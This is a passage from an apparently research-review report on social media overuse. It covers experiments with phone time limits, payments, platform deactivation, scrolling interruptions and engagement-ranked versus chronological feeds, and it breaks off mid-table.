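The evidence for habit came after the payments stopped. Over the next three weeks, the paid group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the unpaid group, and over the three weeks after that, for 12 minutes a day less. The groups had been assigned at random, and neither was still being paid to cut back, so the difference must have come from the paid group's lighter use earlier. Economists call this habit formation, though the mechanism could be fairly benign. Allcott and colleagues mention that people may let online friendships lapse or forget things they had learned about an app.

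The advance notice tested Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, which predicts that people who take habit into account will start cutting down before the payments begin, because a weaker habit makes the paid weeks easier. Participants understood the habit well enough to predict fairly accurately how long the effect would last, but they barely acted on this understanding. In the second half of the notice period they cut their use by about 2 minutes a day, while the researchers' model predicts a cut of 16 minutes for a person who fully weighs the future. The cut was larger in the first half, although someone preparing for the payments would be expected to cut more as they approached. The smokers who cut down before announced tax increases acted with more foresight than these participants.

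This weakens the defence of the viewer whose nightly use grew from 60 minutes to 90. That viewer may well have known the habit would grow and still given that growth almost no weight when deciding whether to watch.

### Limits and self-control

Access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The limits only made it harder to continue, and anyone could have closed the app without them. At some point, 89 percent of the group set a limit tight enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. This suggests that people's choices in the moment did not match their plans, since otherwise the limits should have gone unused.

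If the limits people chose had been impossible to extend, they would have cut 53 minutes a day from people's earlier use. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people used the extensions. It also fell slightly over time, from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to 19 in the final week.

More than half of the saved time, about 12 minutes a day, went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. Participants also reported using the six apps slightly more on other devices. The 22 minutes is therefore a reasonable measure of unwanted time on these apps, but it overstates the reduction in total screen time. The payments, by contrast, caused no detectable shift to other phone apps.

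Allcott and colleagues also measured how much people valued the limits. Participants chose repeatedly between keeping the limits for three more weeks and receiving a sum of money instead, which started at $20 and fell with each choice. On average, they would turn down $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58 percent would turn down some money, and 20 percent would turn down more than $10. The researchers carried out these choices for only about one participant in 500, so the answers were close to hypothetical.

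People sometimes accept commitments for reasons unrelated to self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts to go to the gym more often. Many signed up and exercised more, but part of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and haphazard judgments of what the contracts were worth. A phone user might likewise set a limit because it sounds sensible or because the researchers seem to want it.

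Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits in place for weeks rather than signing up once, and that demand for limits was strongly correlated with other signs of poor self-control. The persistence is convincing, but the correlations in the experiment's appendix are less so. The correlation between how tight a person's limits were and their score on an addiction questionnaire is 0.24, and the correlation between that score and the money they would forgo is only 0.08. The effects of the two treatments may be better support. Both improved people's answers about their own phone use, with effects two to three times as large for those who initially reported more addiction or more interest in cutting down. People in both treatment groups were less likely to report losing sleep or using their phones longer than intended, although limits alone produced no clear gain in general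 well-being.

Participants with neither treatment also predicted their own use. Although the surveys reminded them of their recent average and offered a small reward for accuracy, they guessed about 6 minutes a day too low, an error of 4 percent. The researchers estimate that people underestimate the strength of temptation by about a quarter, so they anticipate most of the problem. This fits fairly well, though not exactly, with the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that users know what a visit is worth to them.

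### From 22 minutes to 48

The experiment's best-known result is a model-based estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice as much as the limits reduced use.

Because habit carries part of each lapse forward, a person who stopped lapsing would gradually lose some of the habit as well. The payment results supply the size of this effect. In the model, one extra minute a day for three weeks directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and less and less from then on. The total is about 0.49. These numbers reproduce what happened after the payments ended:

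- First three weeks: 0.34 × 56 = 19 minutes
- Next three weeks: (0.34 × 19) + (0.10 × 56) = 12 minutes

The added minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the effects multiply. The calculation begins with 24.3 minutes, the effect of the limits in their first three weeks, before habit had much time to respond:

long-run effect = 24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

This step depends on several assumptions. One is that the limits removed the self-control problem entirely. That probably makes the result too low, since people could extend their limits and often did. Allcott and colleagues tried 19 other versions of the calculation, and most gave larger effects.

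The model also assumes that habit decays by the same proportion in every period, and it estimates that proportion from only three numbers, the reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 6.5 to 18 minutes. With everything else unchanged, the same formula would give 39 minutes instead of 48 if that figure were 8, and 62 if it were 15.

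A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes habit responds to limits in the same way as to payments. If it does, the effect of the limits should have grown as the habit weakened, from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and 41 in the following periods, using the paper's estimates. Instead, it shrank to 19 minutes by the last week. The paper acknowledges this tension and suggests that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits may work differently when a tool rather than a price reduces use. Either is possible, but the 31 percent figure is a projection from the measured 16 percent, and nobody observed the extra 24-minute reduction it includes.

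### Who overuses, and what it costs

In their June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues still attribute about a third of use to self-control problems, but they put more emphasis on how much people differ. In their model, these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. (The working paper put 26 percent in the low group.) A feed that discounted everyone's watch time by 31 percent would discount too much for the low group and too little for the high group.

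The researchers inferred this spread from how tight a limit each person set. Someone who overuses an app without realising it, or who doesn't want to restrict it, would therefore appear to have almost no problem.

The brief also estimates the loss from overuse in dollars. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, and limits cut it by 24. In the brief's model, this implies that a charge of about $1.09 an hour would offset the pull of the apps and reduce use to what people would have chosen in advance. The average loss per excess hour is half that amount, because the loss is close to zero for the first minutes beyond the plan and reaches the full rate only for the last ones. The total is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would forgo to keep their limits.

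Across 254 million American users, this adds up to roughly $20.3 billion a year, or $80 each. Allcott and colleagues compare it with consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Estimates of that surplus for individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can use a platform too much and still be much better off with it than without it.

The loss is a rough estimate. It depends on the volunteers resembling the whole country, and it is based on 24 excess minutes a day rather than the 48 from the long-run projection. It also leaves out any lasting effect of heavy use on how people feel, which the experiment couldn't measure.

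### How far the results carry

The participants were volunteers, and two thirds had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of American adults. Adjusting for such differences raised the estimated effect. The experiment took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, which is harder to adjust for. Most participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use, but their answers about self-control were mixed. Compared with 2019, they wanted to cut their use by less, but they were also less likely to think that it improved their lives.

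The participants had an average age of 34, and none were under 18. The main effects were similar among those under 30.

The experiment also took place before short videos had spread across the major platforms, and TikTok was not one of the six apps. The Princeton economist Renjie Bao (2026) argues that short clips worsen self-control because watching one more commits the viewer to so little. If so, the 2020 figures may be too low for today's feeds, but the 2020 data are not enough to estimate by how much.

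Allcott and colleagues asked people in surveys for their ideal daily time on each app and then encouraged them to set it as a limit, which probably explains much of the high take-up. They expect that simply offering the feature would have achieved less. Only about 5 percent of the people they first surveyed already used an app to limit their phone time, and the researchers excluded them. When Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, gave players of an online game optional limits, about a quarter used them, far below the 89 percent take-up in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

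The experiment's most important limit as evidence about what feeds learn is that it did not vary any ranking algorithm; everyone kept using the ordinary versions of the six apps. The results therefore measure the gap between what people do and what they would choose in advance. A feed could treat the unwanted use as preference, but the results don't show that any feed did, or that the ranking created the gap. Phone Dashboard also didn't record what people were looking at, so the unwanted 22 minutes can't be traced to any kind of post. Some of that time was spent in web browsers, where there may have been no feed.

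*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that paid one group to switch off personalised recommendations for four weeks and another to stop using the app altogether. Afterwards, the group that had switched off personalisation used Douyin less than a comparison group did, thought worse of it, and reported working or studying more efficiently. The group that had quit showed no significant change in later use. If habit were the whole explanation, quitting should have had the stronger lasting effect, so personalisation seems to matter in some other way. Perhaps people came to like the app less after a month of the unpersonalised feed. Their lower use doesn't prove that the personalised recommendations had been exploiting them.

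Allcott and colleagues say a better test would have to separate two kinds of app features that both lengthen sessions. Some features make an app more entertaining, so that people looking ahead would want to give themselves more time on it, while others make people want to restrict their future use. In their brief, they call for more research on telling the two apart.

### Choosing a mode instead of a time limit

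A daily cap limits total time on an app, but people often object to only some of that time. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, surveyed 606 American YouTube users about what they wanted to change. Of the 817 goals people gave, 37 percent were about spending less time and 51 percent were about watching more or less of a particular kind of video, which ordinary screen-time tools can't help with.

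The researchers built three versions of an Android app for watching YouTube videos. Explore opened on an endless page of recommendations, played the next video automatically, and secretly added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more tempting. Focus opened on a search box, had no autoplay or related videos, and showed recommendations only if the user turned them on. Switch let people move between the two at any time. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube use tried each version for a week, rating their sessions from 1 to 7 as they went. The table gives the median participant's results.

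| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app over the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Both Focus and Switch beat Explore on all three ratings. Switch clearly beat Focus only on satisfaction. Switch was a weak commitment device, since people could leave Focus mode with a tap, and they changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. Many would search in Focus, watch what they had come for, and then turn on Explore to see related videos. Lukoff and colleagues think this worked because people didn't see the tempting homepage when they arrived with something else in mind.

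A system that ranked the versions by minutes of use would have put Focus first and Switch last, while one that ranked them by videos started would have chosen Explore, which people liked least. Penalising time would also have been a mistake, because it would have ranked Explore above Focus, even though people felt better about the time they spent in Focus.

The comparison favours the alternatives, however. Explore was a worse product than the real YouTube because its searches were altered and YouTube's restrictions on outside developers prevented it from offering personalised recommendations. A personalised version might have been more satisfying and harder to leave. Participants always used Switch in the third week, so they may have spent fewer minutes on it because the novelty had faded. The researchers also didn't measure whether people's use of YouTube itself changed.

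### Interrupting the scroll

Friction is a smaller intervention that leaves the feed unchanged but makes it slightly harder to continue, or at least gives the user a moment to decide whether to. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, it returns control to system 2 when system 1 has kept the user scrolling past the point where system 2 would have stopped.

Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested three kinds of interruption over seven days with 104 Android users in the United States and Britain. Their app detected unbroken scrolling through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. After 15 minutes, it randomly either showed a pop-up suggesting a break, which people could dismiss, scattered dark spots over the screen, or made the phone vibrate. The spots and vibrations built up over three and a half minutes.

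The median time to stop was 7 seconds after the pop-up, 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the first spots. People rated the pop-up highest overall, though its ratings fell quickly among those who had ignored it at first. Compared with the pop-up, the vibrations were especially slow to work on people with low self-control, while the two worked about equally well on people with high self-control. This suggests that gentle friction doesn't suit everyone, since the people who most needed help did best with a plain prompt.

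Seven seconds is a very short time after 15 minutes of scrolling. It suggests that many people had no strong wish to go on and were watching the next video only because it appeared. But there was no group without an interruption, so some of them may have been about to stop anyway. Participants also had a financial reason to stop, because they earned about 50 pence for each questionnaire they completed and the questionnaire appeared only once they had stopped. The median gap before the next recorded session was 3.4 hours, but the app recorded only sessions that passed 15 minutes, so it missed any shorter return. It is unknown whether the interruptions reduced anyone's total use.

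A blank screen may be enough to prompt people to stop watching. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 84 people watched short videos in a laboratory while an app periodically showed them their own face on a live camera, a selfie, their name, or a black screen. Seeing themselves helped people stop. The black screen was meant as the neutral comparison, but it was the version people most wanted to use. In interviews, they said they preferred their faint reflection in the dark glass to the camera image.

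Unlike the limits in the 2020 experiment, these interruptions came from the researchers, so a quick stop is weaker evidence of what a person would have chosen in advance. The two approaches can be combined by having people set their own limits beforehand and wait if they ask for more time when they reach them. Allcott and colleagues explain that if temptation passes quickly, even a two-minute wait means people are no longer deciding about immediate use, which should bring the decision closer to their plan. They are now comparing the delays they assigned in 2020 to see how much waiting is enough. People can immediately override most of the limits built into phones.

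## Experiments that take the platform away

Time limits show how many minutes people would cut from an app they mean to keep. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead pay a randomly chosen group of users to stay off a platform entirely for some weeks and compare them with other users.

The design is a fairly direct test of revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Someone who opens Facebook ten times a day could have done something else each time. If those choices fully showed what the person wanted, losing Facebook should leave them worse off, payment aside, and they should return to their old level of use once the payments stop. A better mood or a lasting drop in use would count against the assumption but wouldn't refute it. People want other things besides a good mood, and the consistent planner in Becker and Murphy's model would also use less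 after a break that had weakened the habit.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran the best-known early experiment of this kind before the 2018 American midterm elections. They recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to quit for four weeks. Those who quit reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

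After the payments ended, the people who had quit used Facebook less than they had before the experiment, a reduction the researchers describe as large and persistent. A month without Facebook also reduced the value people put on it. Before the experiment, the median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks.

The $100 should have stayed roughly the same after a month away if it had measured a settled taste. People may have misjudged what the month would be like, or the habit may have weakened and reduced their demand. Either way, their earlier use was an unreliable guide to what they would want after a break. But the pattern isn't universal, since the people who quit Douyin for four weeks in the experiment described earlier showed no significant change in later use.

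### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

Two years later, Allcott and Gentzkow joined a larger team that worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two parallel experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. All of them spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform they were asked to leave. The outside academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

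The researchers offered 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Both groups had agreed to deactivate and could expect some benefit, which reduces the risk that one group reported feeling better only because it expected to.

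After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time", and the researchers combined the answers into one index. Some people took the offer but logged in anyway. On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the long-break group used the platform, compared with about 90 percent of the comparison group. The standard correction for this divides the gap in mood between the groups by the gap in abstention, which was 0.871 for Facebook. A raw difference of about 0.052 SD becomes an effect of 0.060 SD for someone who stays off completely.

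| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in emotional state (SD) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value on its own | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Value after correction for multiple tests | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Fall in daily use of the platform (minutes) | 37 | 20 |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps (minutes) | 9 | no clear change |

The correction matters because the experiments tracked 61 outcomes, most of them political. With 61 tests and a threshold of 5 percent, about three would pass by chance even if deactivation had no effect. After the correction, the Facebook result still meets the threshold the researchers set in advance, but the Instagram result does not. A reader who cared only about mood before seeing the data could reasonably use the uncorrected p-value of 0.016, and the paper gives both values. Still, the average effect for Instagram is suggestive evidence at most.

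Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than the average. The estimates for young men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 improved more than younger users. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons and did not correct them for multiple tests. The finding about young women is more plausible than an unexpected pattern would be, because it matches a worry many people already had about Instagram, but it needs to be replicated.

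The effects of leaving the platform were not statistically different for people above and below the median level of use, so time spent on it was a poor guide to who would feel better without it. If heavy users were mostly people who couldn't stop, one would expect them to have gained the most.

### Where the time went

The 2018 participants had reported a shift towards life offline. In the 2020 study, researchers could check such reports because over a quarter of the participants let them track their phones. These participants spent about three quarters of the time they saved from Facebook, and all of the time they saved from Instagram, on other apps. Daily use of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and web browsers rose by a few minutes each.

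The experiments mostly compared one set of apps with another, so they don't show what happens when people leave feeds altogether. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from differences between the experience of Facebook or Instagram and that of the replacements, since the Instagram group spent no more time offline than before. If the replacement apps were also harmful, a wider ban might have produced a bigger improvement.

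The participants were also an unusual group. Meta showed the invitation to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one percent of them completed the study. People could join only if they would accept $25 a week to leave the platform, which excluded those who valued it most. The researchers weighted their results to match the wider population of users on race, education, politics and platform use, but weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who would have wanted more money.

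### Expectations and Meta's unpublished study

People who quit Facebook for an experiment know that they have quit. A participant who has read for years that social media is bad for people may feel better after leaving because they expect to, and researchers have no placebo to give the comparison group.

In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of leaving Facebook. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) carries a Reuters account of the project, based on documents quoted in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing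 media narrative" had tainted the findings. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco companies' conduct.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller statement that LegalReader reported, he said that Mercury was a pilot to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that the design had failed to do so. He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". When the filing became public in November 2025, the documents it quoted were still sealed.

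The objection is serious, and a company that sincerely held it might well stop at the pilot. But it applies to every deactivation study, including one that Meta's researchers helped run before the 2020 election and later published with outside academics, which found gains in the same direction. Mercury therefore adds little to what is known about the size of the effect, particularly as the quoted passages give no figures. The dispute is mainly about what Meta knew and whether it was candid. According to the filing, Meta told Congress that it was unable to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

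Other studies are more exposed to expectation effects than the 2020 experiments. One, a study of a one-week "detox", was widely covered in late 2025. Michigan Public's *A short social media detox improves mental health, a study shows* (2025) reported that cutting down for a week significantly reduced young adults' symptoms. According to ICT&Health's *One-week social media pause linked to better mental well-being*, participants used social media as usual for two weeks, then sharply reduced their use for a week, rating their mood daily throughout. Their phones recorded app use automatically, which is better than relying on memory. But comparing the same people before and during a break they know about can't separate the effect of the break from the effect of their expectations, or of anything else that changed that week.

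### What the pooled trials add

Meta-analyses of these trials have produced different results. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), a preregistered meta-analysis of studies in which people gave up social media completely, found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and no sign that longer breaks worked better, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions are providing mental health benefits* (2025), which also covers trials where people only cut down, reports a significant improvement of 0.156 SD. It recommends breaks of at least a week and suggests that about three weeks may be best.

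Small samples partly explain why the results conflict. A simple trial with 75 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.3 SD, so it can't reliably detect an effect of 0.05 SD. Allcott and colleagues collected seven earlier experiments with at least a week of abstinence. The estimated effects ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. Their own Facebook experiment was much larger, with a margin of error of only about 0.03 SD. It deserves more weight than the pool of small studies, and it suggests a real but small average benefit.

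The trials also draw on a narrow range of people. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, gathered 32 reports of randomised trials with 5,544 participants. The average age was 23, women made up 70 percent of a typical sample, and every study used college students or other adults. The trials therefore provide little direct evidence about the teenagers at the centre of the public argument.

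### Wishing that everyone would leave

All of these studies take individuals off a platform that their friends keep using. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, instead asked American college students to put a price on their whole campus leaving together.

The researchers ran the surveys in the summer of 2023, one about TikTok and one about Instagram. Each student first indicated, through a series of choices, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that a computer would draw an offer for one selected student. If the offer was above that student's price, the student would deactivate the account and receive the full offer. Overstating the price could not raise the payment and might lose the student the deal, so the best strategy was to answer truthfully.

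Next, the students put a price on quitting the platform themselves if the researchers also asked all other participating students at their university to quit. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and having every participant, including themselves, deactivate. The researchers used these choices to work out how much each student would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants deactivate. Students who didn't use the platform answered only this last part.

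| Average over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want to quit when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Amount non-users would pay for users to quit | $65 | $39 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average user wanted $55 to give up TikTok and would have paid $24 to be rid of it. Those two answers are consistent if being the only one off the platform is unpleasant. Call the value of using it u(1, X), where X is the share of other people who use it, and the value of staying off u(0, X). Set the value of a world without the platform at zero. Then:

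value of having an account = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X)

For TikTok the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) is −$79. The average user would prefer that no one on campus had TikTok, but would find being the only one without it much worse than using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A standard measure of consumer surplus counts the $55 as the product's benefit, but much of it is the value of avoiding a harm that the product itself created.

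Suppose a student opens Instagram every evening because her friends use it to make weekend plans. She uses it for exactly as long as she planned, doesn't regret it afterwards, and would switch off a time limit if somebody gave her one. She has no self-control problem, and her use is not compulsive in the sense of this report. She would still prefer that nobody at her university had the app, but she can't express that preference through any choice she makes alone.

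A feed that learned from her behaviour would correctly infer that she wants to see her friends' posts, given that they are posting. But it would be a mistake to treat her daily visits as evidence that Instagram has made her life better. A company can also increase use by making it worse for users to stay away, as Bursztyn and colleagues suggest may happen with posts that disappear after a limited time. That increase would look the same in the usage records as one caused by improving the product.

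### How firm the trap is

The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they kept using it. On Instagram, 76 percent mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction. On TikTok, the two reasons were almost equally common, at 40 and 33 percent, and many people may be both afraid to leave and unable to cut down.

The evidence is weaker because the mass departure never took place. The researchers told students it would go ahead if they could recruit two thirds of the students' university, but the survey company's panel covered only about 7 percent of the average student body. The Instagram group put the chance of success at 45 percent, so most seem to have taken the question seriously, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. Still, nobody actually paid to shut down an app. The researchers also acknowledge that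 their wording came close to deception.

The volunteers were also more hostile to the platforms than other students. Only 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and 57 percent of them said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. The average can also mislead, since the median Instagram user placed a positive value of $10 on the app's existence. Although 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown, only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok, so some may want a temporary break more than a permanent end to the app.

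A comparison with navigation apps makes the main result more convincing. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 272 users of services such as Google Maps the same questions. These users also valued the app's existence less than their own access, which suggests that the method, or a general dislike of technology companies, somewhat lowers the value users report for an app's existence. But that value stayed well above zero for navigation apps, and the drop was significantly smaller than for Instagram. In a later brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that only 5 percent of respondents would prefer a world without Maps.

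The students' answers are also in tension with the deactivation experiments. People in the 2020 study left Instagram practically alone, which the students' answers imply is about $53 worse than a world with no Instagram. Yet their mood improved slightly, if it changed at all. The participants were different people, and a mood index may not capture the loss from missing a party they never heard about. The students may also overestimate how left out they would feel. About a third of users who disliked the platforms told the researchers they wouldn't mind being the only one to quit. A mistaken fear of being left out would keep people on the app just as well as an accurate one, though it would be easier to correct.

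### The case that people know what they want

A defender of revealed preference can also cite these experiments. About 90 percent of the students wanted to be paid to leave, and their choices had at least some chance of real consequences. The median Facebook user in 2018 wanted $100 to stay off the platform for four weeks. If 100 million Americans each needed $47 every four weeks to stay off a platform, it would be worth about $61 billion a year to them. That is within the range of $50 billion to over $300 billion that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite for individual platforms.

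By comparison, the harm to mood is slight. The average improvement in 2020 was equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who regards effects below 0.21 SD as hard to tell from noise and those below 0.41 SD as too small for people to notice in daily life. He adds that very large samples make many trivial relationships statistically significant.

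The defender can also argue that mood is only part of what people want, which I think is a better argument than the size of the effect. The 2018 participants who left Facebook felt a little better but knew less about the news. Someone who accepts a slightly worse mood to know what is happening in their country, or how their cousins are, has not made a mistake. The price people ask to quit covers everything they would lose, including what the three questions about feelings leave out.

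Ferguson's thresholds weaken the case for a meaningful effect less than they seem to. Across 419 randomised trials of methods such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, the average psychological intervention improves well-being by 0.27 SD, which would also fall below a threshold of 0.41. Leaving Facebook had about 22 percent of the effect of a typical intervention, and leaving Instagram about 15 percent. Large samples let small effects reach significance, but random assignment removes most of the other causes that produce spurious relationships in surveys. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, call the effects meaningful, though perhaps smaller than social media's fiercest critics might expect. That seems about right for the average, which could hide large gains for some people and harm to others.

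### How a valued platform can be overused

The payment someone wants for quitting reflects the value of all their use, so it can be high even when the last part of that use leaves them worse off. Suppose a man spends an hour a day on Facebook. Over four weeks, the first 40 minutes a day are worth $120 to him, because they include his family's photographs and a group for repairing old radios, and the last 20 minutes do him $20 of harm in lost sleep. He would be right to ask for $100 to leave, but he would be $20 better off if he used Facebook for only 40 minutes a day.

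The 20 minutes would not show up in his price or in his mood after quitting. Quitting takes away both the radio group and the late-night scrolling, so the two effects partly cancel out. A small average change in mood is therefore compatible with very little unwanted use or with a good deal of it, including the estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of time on the apps. Experiments with limits are therefore better evidence of how much use is unwanted.

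The price may overstate the value even of the platform as a whole. The students wanted part of the money as compensation for being left out if they quit while others stayed, and the 2018 participants lowered their valuations after a month away. Neither finding shows that the true surplus is close to zero. The researchers in the 2018 study conclude only that traditional measures may overstate it.

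### A platform is more than its ranking

A person who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also birthday reminders, groups, event invitations, advertisements and the audience for their own posts (though in 2020 they could still use Messenger and WhatsApp). If they feel better, losing any of these could be the reason.

Facebook's early history suggests that a social network can harm its users without a feed ranked by engagement. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared colleges that Facebook reached at different times in 2004 and 2005, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed then, so no algorithm was selecting posts by predicted engagement. The harm was still at least as large as the benefit of quitting in 2020. Comparing themselves with classmates may have been enough to harm students.

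People who quit spent much of the time they saved on TikTok, YouTube and other services that also rank by predicted behaviour, which makes the effect of ranking even harder to isolate. To measure that effect, researchers have to keep people on the platform, with the same friends and posts available, and change only the order in which the posts appear.

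## Experiments that compare the feed with what users say they want

The simplest alternative to ranking by engagement is to show the newest posts first. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

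Both sides in the dispute over engagement would have predicted the drop in use. People would spend less time on a feed if it stopped giving them what they wanted, or if it stopped exploiting their impulses.

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Among those already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, though this could be due to chance. Neither switch significantly affected life satisfaction. This is only weak evidence that the extra use was worthless, because life satisfaction depends on so much else that a slightly more engaging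 app would hardly change it.

Turning the algorithm on shifted opinions about policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, but turning it off did not shift them back. This is probably because people followed accounts the algorithm had shown them, including conservative activists, and kept following them after it was turned off. A chronological feed therefore reflects an earlier algorithm's suggestions as well as what a person would have picked alone, which probably makes the two kinds of feed look more alike than they otherwise would.

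Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, got around this problem with a feed that ignored each user's history. The study ran on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, to which Kalra gives the pseudonym TipTop. From February to December 2023, two million randomly chosen users got posts drawn roughly at random, while six million kept the usual ranking. Kalra analysed the 231,814 of these users who used the app in Hindi and had been active before the experiment.

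In the first month, time on the app fell by 35 percent, but the number of posts people viewed fell by only 14 percent, so they spent roughly a quarter less time on each one. Kalra concludes that users value personalisation because it saves them the trouble of searching. That must be partly right, because much of what people view on TipTop is greetings and devotional posts, often to forward on WhatsApp, and randomly chosen posts are of little use to someone looking for a good-morning picture to send.

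But a random feed removes posts users want, such as the good-morning picture, along with any videos they would have regretted watching. The experiment can't show how much of the lost time came from each kind, because nobody asked users which posts they had wanted.

### Asking about each post

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users what they wanted from their feeds. In February 2023 they recruited American adults on CloudResearch Connect, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week, follow at least 50 accounts and browse with Google Chrome. The researchers paid $10 for each survey, which took about half an hour, and people could take it once in each of four waves. They collected 1,730 usable responses from 806 people.

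Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked homepage, while a screen kept them from reading the tweets before the survey. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. About two tweets typically appeared in both lists. The survey then showed all the tweets in random order.

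For every tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, sad or happy the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. They also marked whether it concerned a political or social issue. If it did, they rated how far it leaned left or right, and said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, choosing "No", "Indifferent" or "Yes".

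The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | – |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

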